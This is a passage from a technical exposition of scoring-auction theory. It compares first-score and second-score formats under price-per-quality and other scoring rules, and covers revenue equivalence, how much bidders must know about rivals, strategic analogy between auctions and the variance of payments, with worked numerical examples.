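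A comparison between firm A and a smaller firm, with a marginal cost of 0.1 and a fixed cost of 0.5, shows why the upward-curving profit is not a problem here. Two of these smaller firms, each supplying half the quality, would together have exactly firm A's costs. Firm A is therefore a double-sized version of the smaller firm, with the same lowest cost per unit of quality. It earns twice as much as the smaller firm at any ratio they might offer. At a ratio of 0.6, for example, firm A earns 0.8 and the smaller firm earns 0.4. Their profits curve in the same proportions, so the two firms choose the same ratio. Under the quality-discount rule, the profits of firms C and D do not curve in the same proportions.

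The buyer can rewrite the formula, for example by taking logarithms, without affecting the test, because all break-even contracts stay the same. But the test does depend on the sellers' costs. If supplying quality *q* cost *m* · (*q* + *q*²) + *f*, break-even effort under price-per-quality would be √(*f*/*m*) + *f*/*m*, which is not linear in *f*, and the fixed-order property would fail. A cap on quality could have the same effect, because break-even effort would rise with the fixed cost up to the cap and then stay flat. Neither change would matter under a quasilinear rule, because a seller's fixed cost would still not affect its quality.

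In price-per-quality auctions where costs have the form *m* · *q*^η + *f*, with η above 1 and no binding cap, each type has the same chance of winning, expected effort and expected payment in the first-score and second-score formats. The average score can still differ. Hanazono and colleagues show in *Beyond Quasilinearity* that when each seller's private information is a single number, the expected price-per-quality ratio is lower in the second-score auction.

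## Equal payments but unequal scores and quality

Feffer derives equal expected payments for first-score and second-score auctions that rank bids by price per unit of quality. Hanazono and colleagues find in *Beyond Quasilinearity* that the average price-to-quality ratio is lower in the second-score format. These results are compatible because neither quality nor the ratio is linear in effort, so their averages can differ between the formats even when average effort and average payment do not.

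### An example with numbers

Suppose two sellers compete under a price-per-quality rule, and providing quality *q* costs a seller *m* · *q*² + *f*. Each seller's strength depends only on the product *K* = *m* · *f*, and the seller with the lower *K* wins in both formats. Suppose also that *K* is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 4. A seller with *m* = 1 and *f* = 1 has the lowest possible *K*, so it is certain to win.

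If this seller must deliver a ratio of *s*, it receives *s* for each unit of quality. Its profit, *s* · *q* − *q*² − 1, is highest at *q* = *s*/2. It then receives *s*²/2 and has a variable cost of *s*²/4, so its profit is *s*²/4 − 1.

In the second-score auction, the rival bids its break-even ratio, 2√*K*, where *K* is now the rival's product. Our seller matches that ratio and supplies quality √*K* at a price of 2*K*, with an effort of *K*. Since *K* averages 2.5, the seller's effort averages 2.5, its payment 5 and its profit 1.5. Its average quality is the average of √*K* for *K* between 1 and 4, which is 14/9, or about 1.556. The average ratio is twice that, about 3.111.

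In the first-score auction, the seller asks for the ratio at which *s*²/4 equals the average *K* of the rivals it beats. This average is 2.5, so the ratio is 2√2.5, or about 3.162. The seller offers quality 1.581 at a price of 5 and earns 1.5. If it asked for a ratio of 3.3, it would earn 1.72 per win but win only 85% of the time, so it would earn 1.47 on average. If it asked for 3, it would still win for certain but earn only 1.25.

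| Seller with *m* = 1, *f* = 1 | First-score | Second-score, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 100% | 100% |
| Effort | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Payment | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Profit | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Price per unit of quality | 3.162 | 3.111 |
| Quality | 1.581 | 1.556 |

The first four rows agree, as Feffer's result requires, and the ratio is lower in the second-score auction, as Hanazono and colleagues find.

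The formats differ because this seller always delivers the same contract in the first-score auction, while its contract in the second-score auction depends on the rival. Against a rival with *K* = 1, it delivers quality 1 at a price of 2. Against a rival with *K* = 4, it delivers quality 2 at a price of 8. Across these two contracts, effort averages 2.5 and price averages 5, but quality averages only 1.5. Each extra unit of quality takes more effort than the last, so a seller gets more quality from the same total effort if it supplies the same quality every time.

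The same reasoning works for any exponent η above 1. At the seller's best quality, its payment is *m* · η times its effort, quality is effort to the power 1/η, and the ratio is proportional to effort to the power 1 − 1/η. Quality and the ratio both rise more slowly as effort increases, so by Jensen's inequality, variation in effort around a given average lowers the average of each. The second-score auction has this variation, so it gives the buyer a better ratio but less quality.

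### Which format the buyer should prefer

The second-score auction is better for a buyer that wants the lowest average ratio. But if the buyer instead values each unit of quality at a fixed positive amount, it gains more from the first-score auction, because it pays the same on average and gets more quality. At a value of 10 per unit, the buyer in the example gains 15.81 − 5 = 10.81 from the first-score auction and 15.56 − 5 = 10.56 from the second-score auction.

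Even a buyer interested in price per unit of quality must decide how to average it. Suppose a ministry buys from this seller many times, against different rivals, and divides its total spending by the total quality it receives. It pays 3.162 per unit in the first-score auction and 5/1.556, or about 3.214, in the second-score auction. The first-score auction now looks cheaper because, in the second-score auction, the price per unit is higher on contracts with higher quality, and those contracts count for more in the totals.

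Hanazono and colleagues note that relabelling a score leaves bids and contracts unchanged but can change which format has the better expected score. If the buyer scored offers by the square of the ratio, the average score in the example would be 10 in both formats. If the buyer used the cube, the average would be about 31.6 in the first-score auction and 33.1 in the second-score auction, so the first-score auction would do better. Ranking formats by expected score is useful to a buyer only if the published score measures what the buyer wants to average.

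The differences in this example are small. Averaged over both sellers' possible types, the ratio is 3.458 in the first-score auction and 3.437 in the second-score auction, a gap of about 0.6%.

### When sellers differ in one number

Hanazono and colleagues assume that each seller's private information is a single number, θ. Cost rises with quality at an increasing rate, and a higher θ raises the cost of every quality level and never lowers marginal cost. Their model therefore allows many more cost curves than Feffer's, but it does not let fixed cost and marginal cost vary independently across sellers.

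They compare a seller under the price-per-quality rule to a firm in a competitive market. The ratio corresponds to the market price of a unit of quality, and the firm produces until its marginal cost equals that price. Its break-even ratio is its lowest average cost. The winner usually receives more than its break-even ratio per unit of quality, so it supplies more quality than the amount that minimizes its average cost.

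This comparison directly proves that the second-score auction has the lower expected ratio. In that auction, the winner receives the runner-up's lowest average cost for each unit. In the first-score auction, the equilibrium ratio is the expected average cost of the closest rival at the quality that rival offers. Because the rival also asks for more than it needs to break even, it offers more quality than the level that minimizes its average cost, so its average cost is above the minimum.

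In the example, a rival with *m* = 1 and *f* = 2 has a lowest average cost of 2.828. In the first-score auction, it offers quality 1.732 at a ratio of 3.464, and its average cost at that quality is 2.887. Across rivals, the mean of the lowest average costs is 3.111, and the mean of the average costs at the qualities offered is 3.162. These are the two ratios in the table.

The ranking can reverse when sellers bid a unit price and the buyer then decides how much to buy. Hanazono and colleagues (2013) cite Hansen's 1988 analysis of this case. A higher unit price reduces the quantity sold, whereas under the price-per-quality rule a higher ratio leads the seller to supply more. Hansen's bidders therefore have less to gain from bidding a high price, so they bid more aggressively in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction.

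According to the 2025 version of *Beyond Quasilinearity*, expected quality is higher in the first-score auction if marginal cost rises with quality at a constant or increasing rate. Quality then responds no more strongly to the ratio at high ratios than at low ones. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With Feffer's costs and an exponent between 1 and 2, marginal cost rises at a decreasing rate, but the argument from average effort still implies higher quality in the first-score auction.

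Expected price is harder to rank, because price is the ratio times quality and the two rise together. When sellers differ only in their fixed costs, the ranking depends on the elasticity of marginal cost, the percentage by which marginal cost rises when quality rises by 1%. The first-score auction has the higher expected price if this elasticity increases with quality, and the second-score auction does if it decreases. If the elasticity is constant, as it is for *m* · *q*^η, expected prices are equal.

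One of their cost functions, *q*² + *b* · *q* + *f*, shows all three cases. Suppose *b* is the same for both sellers and *f* is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 4. A seller with *f* = 1 supplies the same quality as before, whatever *b* is, and earns 1.5 in either format.

| *b* | Average price, first-score | Average price, second-score | Average ratio, first-score | Average ratio, second-score |
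|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.581 | 6.556 | 4.162 | 4.111 |
| 0 | 5.000 | 5.000 | 3.162 | 3.111 |
| −0.5 | 4.209 | 4.222 | 2.662 | 2.611 |

In the last row, the first-score auction gives the buyer more quality for less money on average, but its average ratio is higher. Hanazono and colleagues conclude that a buyer who mainly wants higher quality at lower expense may do better with the first-score auction. The middle row uses the cost function from Feffer's model, in which every seller has the same marginal cost. In that case, the two papers describe the same auction, and their results for the payment agree.

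### When only fixed costs are private

In Dastidar's model, quality *q* costs *c*(*q*) + θ, where all sellers share the cost curve *c* and only the fixed cost θ is private.

The seller first finds the contracts at which the rule compensates it exactly for the marginal cost of quality. If *S*(*p*, *q*) is the score, with higher scores better, these contracts satisfy

−*S*_q/*S*_p = *c*′(*q*),

where *S*_q and *S*_p are the rates at which the score changes with quality and price. In the second-score auction, the seller picks the one with *p* − *c*(*q*) = θ, which just covers its fixed cost. In the first-score auction, it picks the one with

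*p* − *c*(*q*) = θ + γ(θ),

where γ(θ) is the expected gap between its own fixed cost and that of its closest higher-cost rival.

In one of Dastidar's examples, the score is quality divided by price, *c*(*q*) is *q*²/2, and each of two sellers has a θ equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. A seller with θ = 1 bids quality 1.732 at a price of 3 in the first-score auction and quality 1.414 at a price of 2 in the second-score auction. Dastidar's general results on price and quality compare bids like these. But the winner of a second-score auction only has to match the runner-up's score, so it can deliver a different quality and price from those it bid. This seller delivers an average quality of 1.724 at an average price of 3. The quality delivered therefore differs between the formats by less than 0.01 on average, although the quality bid differs by 0.32.

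Dastidar also shows that adding rivals leaves second-score bids unchanged but always improves the scores of first-score bids. When the score is quality divided by price, first-score bidders improve it by lowering both price and quality. With three rivals instead of one, the seller with θ = 1 offers quality 1.581 at a price of 2.5.

The average score in the two-seller example is 0.5487 in the first-score auction and 0.5523 in the second-score auction. The averages can be equal even when the scoring rule is not quasilinear. Dastidar gives the example of 10*q* − *p*², with *c*(*q*) = *q* and the same two sellers. Each seller asks for a price of 5, whatever its fixed cost, and competes on quality alone. Profit is then linear in the score, so the average score is the same in both formats, at 25/3.

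Dastidar argues that the ranking of expected scores depends on the distribution of types as well as on the curvature of the scoring rule. Dastidar's 2016 revision shows that, under most nonlinear rules, two conditions are together sufficient for the second-score auction to have the higher expected score. Higher fixed costs must be no more common than lower ones, and the density at the highest fixed cost must be large enough. One exception is a rule under which the buyer minimises the cube of the price-per-quality ratio, when costs are *q*²/2 + θ. In that case, the first-score auction does better under any distribution, by Jensen's inequality.

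Both versions of the paper also contain an example in which a different distribution appears to reverse the ranking under quality divided by price. Fixed costs lie between 1.2 and about 1.204, and the reported average scores are 0.6469 for the first-score auction and 0.6449 for the second-score auction. But even a seller with the lowest fixed cost, 1.2, cannot offer a score above 1/√2.4, or about 0.6455, without losing money. The first-score average cannot exceed this limit, so the reversal must be a numerical error. With quadratic costs, the second-score auction gives the higher average score under this rule whatever the distribution.

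Hanazono and colleagues (2013) explain when the distribution can matter. Lower scores are better in their setting. If every seller's profit curves upwards as a function of the score it delivers, the second-score auction has the better expected score under any distribution, and if every seller's profit curves downwards, the first-score auction does. The distribution can change the ranking only when neither condition holds, for instance because profit curves upwards over some scores and downwards over others.

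*On Some Aspects of Scoring Auctions* (Dastidar, 2017) uses two examples to show that the second-score auction can have a higher expected score without higher total expected welfare. The same is true of the example with *K* between 1 and 4, if welfare means the value of quality minus its cost. The seller's average cost is 3.5 in both formats, but the first-score auction produces more quality.

Dastidar's assumption is narrower than Feffer's in one respect, because Feffer's sellers can also differ in marginal cost. The 2014 paper allows a type with many components, but they may affect only the fixed cost, so they reduce to one number. Feffer's *m* multiplies effort, so it does not fit this form. But under the price-per-quality rule with η above 1, Feffer's two numbers also reduce to one, *m* · *f*^(η−1), when a seller chooses a score. The 2013 paper covers such types, so its ranking of expected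 ratios also applies to Feffer's sellers.

### Lowering the ratio with a subsidy

Even a buyer that wants the lowest possible ratio can do better than announce the ratio as its score. Hanazono and colleagues consider the rule

(*p* − *t*)/*q*,

where *t* is a small positive number. This amounts to paying the winner a fixed subsidy of *t* on top of a price-per-quality contract. It makes quality count for less, as in Che's optimal quasilinear rule. In their one-number model, if a higher θ also means a higher marginal cost, a small enough subsidy lowers the actual price per unit of quality in a second-score auction, even after counting the subsidy as part of the price. It does so for every pair of lowest and second-lowest types that differ, and not just on average.

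Suppose both sellers have a fixed cost of 1, but one has a marginal cost of 1 and the other 1.44. Without a subsidy, the weaker seller breaks even at a ratio of 2.4. The stronger seller wins and supplies quality 1.2 at a price of 2.88. With a subsidy of 0.1, the weaker seller's break-even ratio falls to 2.277. The winner now supplies quality 1.138 for a total of 2.692, a ratio of 2.365.

The subsidy lets the weaker seller cut its ratio by about 0.12, because it would spread the money over a quality of only about 0.8. The buyer pays the subsidy to the stronger seller, which supplies more quality, so the subsidy adds only about 0.09 per unit of quality. If the sellers differed only in their fixed costs, both would supply the same quality at any ratio, and this advantage would disappear.

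With Feffer's two-number types, the subsidy can even raise the ratio. Suppose the runner-up has *m* = 1 and *f* = 1.44, and the winner has *m* = 1.25 and *f* = 0.8. The ratio without a subsidy is again 2.4, but this time the winner supplies less quality than the runner-up would. A subsidy of 0.1 then increases the ratio to about 2.423.

Hanazono and colleagues do not derive the best rule for a buyer that wants to minimise the ratio of price to quality. The standard method, from Myerson's work on optimal auctions, works only if the expected price determines the buyer's expected utility. For this buyer, two auctions with the same expected price can give different expected utilities.

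## How much a bidder must know about its rivals

To choose its bid, a seller needs no information about its rivals in a second-score auction, but it does in a first-score auction. Two numbers about the rivals are enough if the scoring rule gives the two formats equal interim outcomes under every distribution of types. Feffer proves that under any other rule, no finite list of such numbers is enough.

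### Two averages are enough

Feffer measures information in moments. A moment is the average of some fixed function over the distribution of rivals' types. For example, if the function equals 1 for rivals with a value below 0.6 and 0 for all others, the moment is the share of rivals with a value below 0.6.

In a first-price auction with two bidders, a bidder with value *v* bids the average value of a weaker rival. This bid is a ratio of two moments:

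*b*(*v*) = E[*Y*, counted as 0 unless *Y* < *v*] / P(*Y* < *v*),

where *Y* is the rival's value. If values are evenly spread from 0 to 1, type 0.6 divides 0.18 by 0.6 and bids 0.30.

The numerator is the bidder's expected payment, and the denominator is its chance of winning. In an all-pay auction, the bid is just the numerator, so the bidder needs to know only one moment.

The break-even imitation formula gives the same kind of ratio in scoring auctions. For firm A, when the score is quality minus price, the two moments are 2 and 2/3. Dividing the first by the second gives 3, the stand-ins' average fixed cost, which led to A's price of 8.

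Firm A doesn't need to know how its weaker rivals' break-even scores are distributed. Its best offer would be the same whether those scores were spread evenly from 0 to 4 or bunched tightly around 2. It also needs no details about the stronger rivals beyond their total share. But a firm with a different break-even score beats a different set of rivals, so it needs its own two averages.

A could not work out its offer from a single moment. Suppose the stand-ins of the rivals A beats have an average fixed cost of 3, and a small share of the rivals that beat A is replaced by rivals whose stand-ins have a fixed cost of exactly 3. The average among beaten rivals stays at 3, so A's offer does not change. If that average had been 2, the same replacement would have raised it, and A would have asked for a higher price. Any single moment changes by the same amount in both cases, so A could not use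 it to tell whether to change its offer.

### Why the alternative is infinitely many

Feffer's main theorem divides first-score auctions into those where every type can work out its equilibrium bid from two moments and those where no finite number of moments is enough for every type. In a later version of the paper, Feffer calls the number of moments required an auction's "belief precision". With the cost function *m* · *q*^η + *f* and η above 1, quasilinear and price-per-quality rules belong to the first group and quality-discount rules to the second.

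How much a seller must know about its rivals depends on whether the fixed-order property holds. If the order of types is fixed, the seller knows in advance which rivals it beats and what their stand-ins' fixed costs are, so it knows which two functions to average. If the order depends on the distribution, the seller must know the distribution to tell which rivals to include.

Firms C and D show the difficulty. Under the quality-discount rule, C beats the version of D with a fixed cost of 0.494 when competition is strong, but loses to it when competition is weak. In the strong market, C's best offer depends on how common firms like D are compared with firms that beat C. In the weak market, D is one of the firms that beat C, so C can ignore changes in how common firms like D are relative to the others that beat it.

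To turn this into a proof, suppose a seller can work out its score from *n* moments, which average the functions ζ₁ to ζₙ. If rivals of type τ become slightly more common, the effect on the seller's score is

ψ(τ) = *w*₁ · ζ₁(τ) + … + *w*ₙ · ζₙ(τ).

The weights *w* can change with the distribution, but the functions cannot. Feffer then shows that ψ has the same value for all rivals that beat the seller, because a shift among them does not affect the seller's bid. Feffer also shows that ψ has a different value for rivals that the seller only just beats, because replacing stronger rivals with these makes the seller's best offer more competitive.

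If the order of types is not fixed, one can change the distribution in steps so that the seller beats one new rival type at each step. The table shows three such steps. The blank cells do not matter for the argument.

| | First distribution | Second distribution | Third distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival 1 | just beaten | | |
| Rival 2 | beats the seller | just beaten | |
| Rival 3 | beats the seller | beats the seller | just beaten |

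With a single moment, ψ is one function multiplied by a weight. No function can work for both distributions, because it must have the same value for rivals 2 and 3 under the first, where both beat the seller, and different values under the second, where the seller beats only one of them.

A second moment would solve this problem, because the weights could shift from one function to the other, but a fourth rival and a fourth distribution would then create a new problem. In general, *n* moments can account for at most *n* such distinctions, and Feffer uses *n* + 2 rivals and *n* + 2 distributions to produce *n* + 1 of them. In matrix terms, the full table of effects has rank at least *n* + 1, but a table built from *n* functions has rank at most *n*. This holds for every *n*, so no finite number of moments is enough.

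### Learning without a common prior

Unlike sellers in the standard model, Feffer's sellers start without knowing the distribution of types and have no common prior beliefs about it. Each seller learns its own costs, privately chooses a finite number of the distribution's moments to investigate, learns their exact values, and then bids. Feffer compares this to market research before a large government contract, which may come up too rarely for firms to learn from past auctions.

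Many distributions fit what a seller has learned, and the seller has no rational way to choose among them. Feffer therefore looks for a coarse beliefs equilibrium, in which each seller has a bid that is best under every belief consistent with its information. Each seller assumes only that its rivals choose their information well and bid optimally, without seeing what they have learned.

Feffer shows that a coarse beliefs equilibrium exists exactly when each type can learn enough to determine its ordinary equilibrium bid. One can therefore check existence by looking only at the ordinary equilibrium for each possible distribution, without considering the many beliefs a seller could hold about its rivals' beliefs. When the condition holds, a seller's rivals bid as they would if everyone knew the true distribution. The seller's own ordinary equilibrium bid is best against them for each distribution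 that fits its information, and so also for any mixture of those distributions.

The auction then has the same outcome as if the distribution were common knowledge, although no seller knows all of it. Feffer compares this to Hayek's argument that markets use knowledge scattered among many people.

Other work relaxes the standard assumption. Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, call a mechanism simple if participants can choose well using only their beliefs about others' preferences and certainty that the others are rational. Participants don't need beliefs about what others believe, but their beliefs about preferences can be as detailed as necessary. In *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026), players start with different beliefs about the distribution of types and update them as they observe past types, but each player knows what the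 others believe.

A bidder may also know too little about its rivals to work out what to bid. Suppose firm A knows only that its rival's break-even score averages 3. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 6, A should offer a score of 2, but if they are spread evenly from 2 to 4, it should offer 3. *Worst-case equilibria in first-price auctions* (Gretschko and Mass, 2024) studies bidders who know the mean of their rivals' values and the range of possible values. Each bidder prepares for the combination of beliefs and equilibrium bidding that would leave it worst off. Bidders with values below the mean then bid their full value, and those with values above it bid less. Whatever the true distribution of values, the seller earns more than in a second-price auction, so revenue equivalence fails.

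Kumar (2025), in *Prior-Independent Bidding Strategies for First-Price Auctions*, derives bids that use no information about rivals. These bids minimise the bidder's worst-case regret, but they may not be best responses to what the rivals actually do.

### How far the result extends

Feffer's result extends from one rival to several, but a seller then has to learn averages for the strongest of them. Suppose firm A faces three rivals, each with a one-third chance of being stronger than A. If the weaker types' break-even scores are spread evenly from 0 to 4, the highest score among three weaker rivals averages 3, and A offers quality 10 at a price of 7. If the scores are bunched around 2, the highest is also close to 2, and A offers the same quality at a price of about 8. The averages for a single rival are the same in both cases, so they no longer determine the bid.

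Feffer suggests that a researcher could estimate such averages by collecting a sample of firms, repeatedly drawing groups from it and recording the strongest firm in each. This works only if the researcher knows how to rank the firms, which again requires a fixed order.

Feffer's stand-ins rely on the fixed cost being separate from the cost of quality, but this assumption matters less under quasilinear rules. Under these rules, Asker and Cantillon's pseudotypes rank sellers for much more general costs, and knowing two averages over pseudotypes is enough for a bidder facing one rival. Feffer calls his own result "fairly trivial" in this simpler setting.

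The negative half of the theorem also depends on how little sellers know at the start. Feffer allows every distribution with a positive density over the rectangle of possible costs. If sellers already knew that the distribution belonged to a family with, say, three unknown parameters, a few well-chosen moments could identify it. Sellers could then work out their bids under any scoring rule, including a quality-discount rule.

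A seller could also study its rivals' past bids instead of their costs. Gretschko and Mass point out that a first-price bidder with an independent private value needs to know only how its competitors bid. With enough records from comparable auctions, a seller could estimate its chance of winning at each score without ranking anyone's costs. But buyers do not always publish the bids, and some auctions happen only once.

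Estimates are also noisy in practice, whereas Feffer's sellers learn their moments exactly. *Learning Utilities and Equilibria in Non-Truthful Auctions* (Fu and Lin, 2020) shows that in first-price auctions with *n* bidders, about *n*/ε² samples of bidders' values are enough to estimate expected payoffs to within ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Nearly that many are necessary. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many samples.

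This result covers all strategies in which bids never fall as values rise. *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions* (Fu and Lin, 2025) gives an example of what goes wrong without that restriction. Suppose one bidder bids 1/2, and its rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The rival could bid below 1/2 at every value in the sample and above 1/2 at all others. Judging by the sample, the first bidder would always win, but it would almost always lose.

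Small errors may not cost a seller much. Against the weaker competition in the earlier example, firm C would lose less than 0.1% of its expected profit if it offered firm D's best score instead of its own. Feffer's theorem covers only exactly optimal bids, so it does not rule out a nearly optimal bid based on a few averages, even under a quality-discount rule.

Feffer's proof also assumes, for tractability, that a seller's bid changes smoothly with the moments it learns and with its fixed cost. The rank argument compares the effects of very small changes in the distribution, so it does not apply to strategies with jumps or kinks.

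### Carrying a strategy over to another auction

Bidders often face a series of auctions with slightly different rules. In Chile, hospitals buy medicines through a public platform and choose their own weights for price, delivery terms and other criteria, so a supplier may bid in hundreds of auctions with different weights. Feffer and Tokarski ask when a bidder who understands the equilibrium of one auction can work out the equilibrium of another.

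Let *U*(*t*, *a*) be the payoff of type *t* in the first auction when the bidders choose the bids *a*, and let *U*′ be the payoff in the second. The strategic analogy mentioned earlier then requires a rule α that translates each bidder's bids and a rule τ that translates its types, such that

*U*′(*t*, α(*a*)) = κ(*t*) · *U*(τ(*t*), *a*) + δ(*t*), with κ(*t*) > 0.

Multiplying a type's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change its best bid. An equilibrium of the first auction therefore translates into an equilibrium of the second, as long as one also translates the distribution of types. To know the second auction's equilibrium, bidders must know the first's and understand the translation, and it must be common knowledge that everyone reasons this way.

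First-price auctions with different minimum bids are strategically analogous. In the earlier example, two bidders have values evenly spread from 0 to 1, and the minimum bid is 1/2. A bidder with value 0.6 can subtract 1/2 from every value and bid, then imagine an auction with no minimum bid in which its own value is 0.1 and its rival's is evenly spread from −0.5 to 0.5. A rival with a negative value stays out. The bidder's best bid in this imagined auction is about 0.008, so it bids about 0.508 in the real one, which matches the direct calculation.

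Strategic analogy is separate from revenue equivalence. The minimum bid raises average revenue, but bidders can still reason as before. First-price and second-price auctions have equal revenue in the standard setting, but they are not strategically analogous, because the translation preserves dominant strategies and only the second-price auction has them.

Feffer and Tokarski show that an auction with an entry fee is not analogous to one with a minimum bid, even though the two bring in the same revenue in the earlier example. A bidder facing a minimum bid needs to know only its own value to decide whether to take part, but a bidder facing a fee must also estimate its chance of winning, because it pays the fee even if it loses. Auctions with different positive fees are analogous to one another, since doubling the fee along with every value and every bid doubles all payoffs.

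Feffer and Tokarski also study procurement auctions in which each seller has a fixed, publicly known quality score and bids only a price. If the buyer subtracts a weighted price from a weighted quality score, the analogy still holds when the weights change. Suppose the weight on price falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the weight on quality rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A seller with a quality score of 10 can find the best price it would bid under the old weights if its cost were 5 lower, then add 5. A rival with a quality score of 7 would use 3.5 instead. If each seller adds its own adjustment to its price, every total score becomes 0.8 times what it was, so the same seller wins.

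The analogy fails if the price score is instead the lowest price offered divided by the seller's own price, unless all sellers have the same quality score. Suppose two sellers have quality scores of 1 and 0.5. If price has a weight of 0.2, the weaker seller's total score is at most 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, while its rival always scores more than 0.8, so the weaker seller cannot win at any price. If the weight on price rises to 0.5, the weaker seller can score up to 0.75 and wins if its rival's price is more than twice its own. Relabelling prices and costs cannot turn an auction that this seller never wins into one that it sometimes wins.

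## What equal outcomes fix about strategies, and what they leave open

In a first-score auction, a bidder's chance of winning, expected effort and expected payment are enough to work out its offer. These three quantities are not enough in a second-score auction, because the contract the winner delivers depends on the runner-up's score.

### From outcomes back to offers

Feffer notes that a first-score winner's effort does not depend on which rival it beat. A type that always makes the same offer delivers the same contract every time it wins, so

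effort = expected effort ÷ chance of winning, and price = expected payment ÷ chance of winning.

For firm A, this gives the offer found earlier, quality 10 at a price of 8, without using the scoring rule. The calculation would mislead only if a type chose at random between several offers, because the division would then average different contracts.

In a second-score auction, the same division gives averages over rivals. In the earlier price-per-quality example, the seller with *m* = 1 and *f* = 1 delivered a quality from 1 to 2, depending on the rival, and its own bid affected only whether it won.

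Many second-price bids can therefore produce the same outcome. Suppose a bidder has a value of 0.6 and its rival has a value of either 0.2 or 0.9. If the rival bids its value, every bid between 0.2 and 0.9 gives the first bidder the same chance of winning and the same payments.

When values have no gaps, one can recover second-price bids by comparing neighbouring types. Suppose there are two bidders whose values are evenly spread from 0 to 1. Type 0.60 wins 60% of the time and expects to pay 0.18, while type 0.61 wins 61% of the time and expects to pay 0.18605. The higher type pays 0.00605 more for one more win in every hundred auctions, or 0.605 per extra win, so the rivals that only it beats must bid 0.605 on average. If both bidders use the same increasing strategy, these rivals have values between 0.60 and 0.61, and repeating the calculation for all types shows that everyone bids its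 value. Without a common increasing strategy, 0.605 would still be the average of some of the rival's bids, but one could not tell which types made them.

### Bids that never win

For a type that never wins, the division is zero by zero, so its bid is undetermined. In the first-price auction with a minimum bid of 1/2, for example, a buyer with a value of 0.3 can stay out or submit any bid below 1/2.

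A losing bid can change what the winner pays. Suppose one buyer's value is always 0.4 and the other's is uniformly distributed from 0.5 to 1. In a second-price auction, the stronger buyer bids its value and wins. The weaker buyer gets nothing whether it bids 0.40 or 0.45, but the winner pays 0.05 more when the losing bid is 0.45. Both pairs of strategies are equilibria with the same allocation. Their revenue differs because the stronger buyer's lowest type gets a different payoff in each, so the second premise of the revenue equivalence theorem does not hold.

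### Equilibria with a different winner

A second-price auction also has equilibria in which the bidder with the lower value can win. Suppose two buyers have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one always bids 1 while the other always bids 0. The first buyer wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by paying 1, which is at least as much as the object is worth to it. Neither can gain by changing its bid, and the seller earns zero instead of the 1/3 it would earn on average if both bid their values.

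The payment formula still holds here. The first buyer wins with probability 1 at every value, so the formula gives an expected payment of *v* − *v* = 0. This equilibrium has a different allocation rule from the usual one, so the theorem does not imply that the two raise the same revenue.

The same thing can happen in a second-score auction. If break-even scores lie between 0 and 6, one seller could always bid a score of 6 and the other 0. The first seller would always win and deliver a contract with a score of 0, whereas the buyer gets an average score of 2 when both sellers bid their break-even contracts. Hanazono and colleagues (2016) prove that the second-score equilibrium is unique, but only among equilibria in weakly dominant strategies, which excludes such cases.

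First-price auctions are less prone to this problem. *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (2022) credits Chawla and Hartline with showing that when all values come from the same distribution, a first-price auction has only one equilibrium, in which the bidder with the highest value wins. According to *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022), bidders with the same distribution must use the same strategy even if other bidders have different distributions. But a first-price auction can have several equilibria when bidders' distributions differ.

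### The spread of payments

Two auctions can have the same average revenue but different risk for the seller. The table is again based on two bidders with values evenly spread from 0 to 1.

| Format | Revenue | Average | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Half the higher value | 1/3 | 1/72 | 0.12 |
| All-pay | Half the sum of the squared values | 1/3 | 2/45 | 0.21 |
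| Second-price | The lower value | 1/3 | 1/18 | 0.24 |

A winner of type 0.6 always pays 0.3 in the first-price auction. In the second-price auction, the same winner pays anything from 0 to 0.6, depending on the rival, but the average is still 0.3.

In the all-pay auction, each bidder's payment depends only on its own value, so it varies less than in the other two formats. Its variance is 1/45, compared with 5/144 in the first-price auction. But the seller cares about the sum of the two payments. In the first-price auction, one bidder pays nothing whenever the other pays, which offsets much of the variation. In the all-pay auction, the two payments are independent, so their variances add.

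Waehrer, Harstad and Rothkopf proved in 1998 that when losers pay nothing, the seller's revenue varies least if winners pay their bids. Bojko and colleagues extend this result to rules that also charge losers, provided that the bidder with the highest value wins, all bidders' values come from the same distribution and no bidder receives money.

The result can fail if the bidders' values have different distributions. In one example, bidder 1's value is below *z* with probability *z*, and bidder 2's with probability *z*². Among rules that give the object to the bidder with the higher value, the least risky one sometimes charges bidder 1 when bidder 2 gets the object. Under this rule, the variance of revenue is about a sixth lower than if each winner paid an amount that depended only on their own value.

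If the seller may also pay bidders, it can remove the risk entirely. Bojko and colleagues describe a construction by Esö and Futó from 1999. For two bidders with evenly spread values, bidder 1 pays

*v*₁²/2 + 1/6 − *v*₂²/2,

and bidder 2 pays the same with the two values swapped. Type 0.6 still expects to pay 0.18, but the seller now receives exactly 1/3 every time. If the values are 0.6 and 0.1, the first bidder pays about 0.342 and the second receives about 0.008.

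A seller of several objects can guarantee a fixed revenue without paying any bidder. Bojko and colleagues consider three bidders with uniformly distributed values who compete for two identical objects. If the middle value is *w*, the highest bidder pays (2 − *w*)/4 and the next pays *w*/4, so the total is always 1/2. However, the highest bidder can pay more than the object is worth to it. With values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it pays 0.45 for an object it values at 0.3.

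### When a candidate bid fails

The bids that the payment formula yields are only candidates, and a candidate can fail even if it rises with value. Suppose the winner pays twice the loser's bid minus its own, and the two values are evenly spread from 0 to 1. The strategy

*b*(*v*) = *v* − *v* · ln *v*

gives type *v* the required expected payment of *v*²/2. It rises with value, from 0 to 1, and no type gains by copying another. But a bidder could bid 3, which no type is supposed to do. It would win for certain and pay 2 × 0.75 − 3 = −1.5 on average, so the seller would be paying it to take the object. The candidate is not an equilibrium.

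The payment formula can't be used to detect this problem because it is based only on comparisons between types. In a first-score auction, a seller can also offer combinations of price and quality that no type offers. We therefore need to check that each seller has chosen the best quality for its score, and then that it couldn't earn more by offering a different score.

### Turning one equilibrium into another

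Szentes (2005), in *Equilibrium transformations and the Revenue Equivalence Theorem*, avoids much of this checking by starting from a known equilibrium. If all bidders bid their values in the second-price auction, each type's average payment per win becomes its bid in the first-price auction, as before, so type 0.6 bids 0.3.

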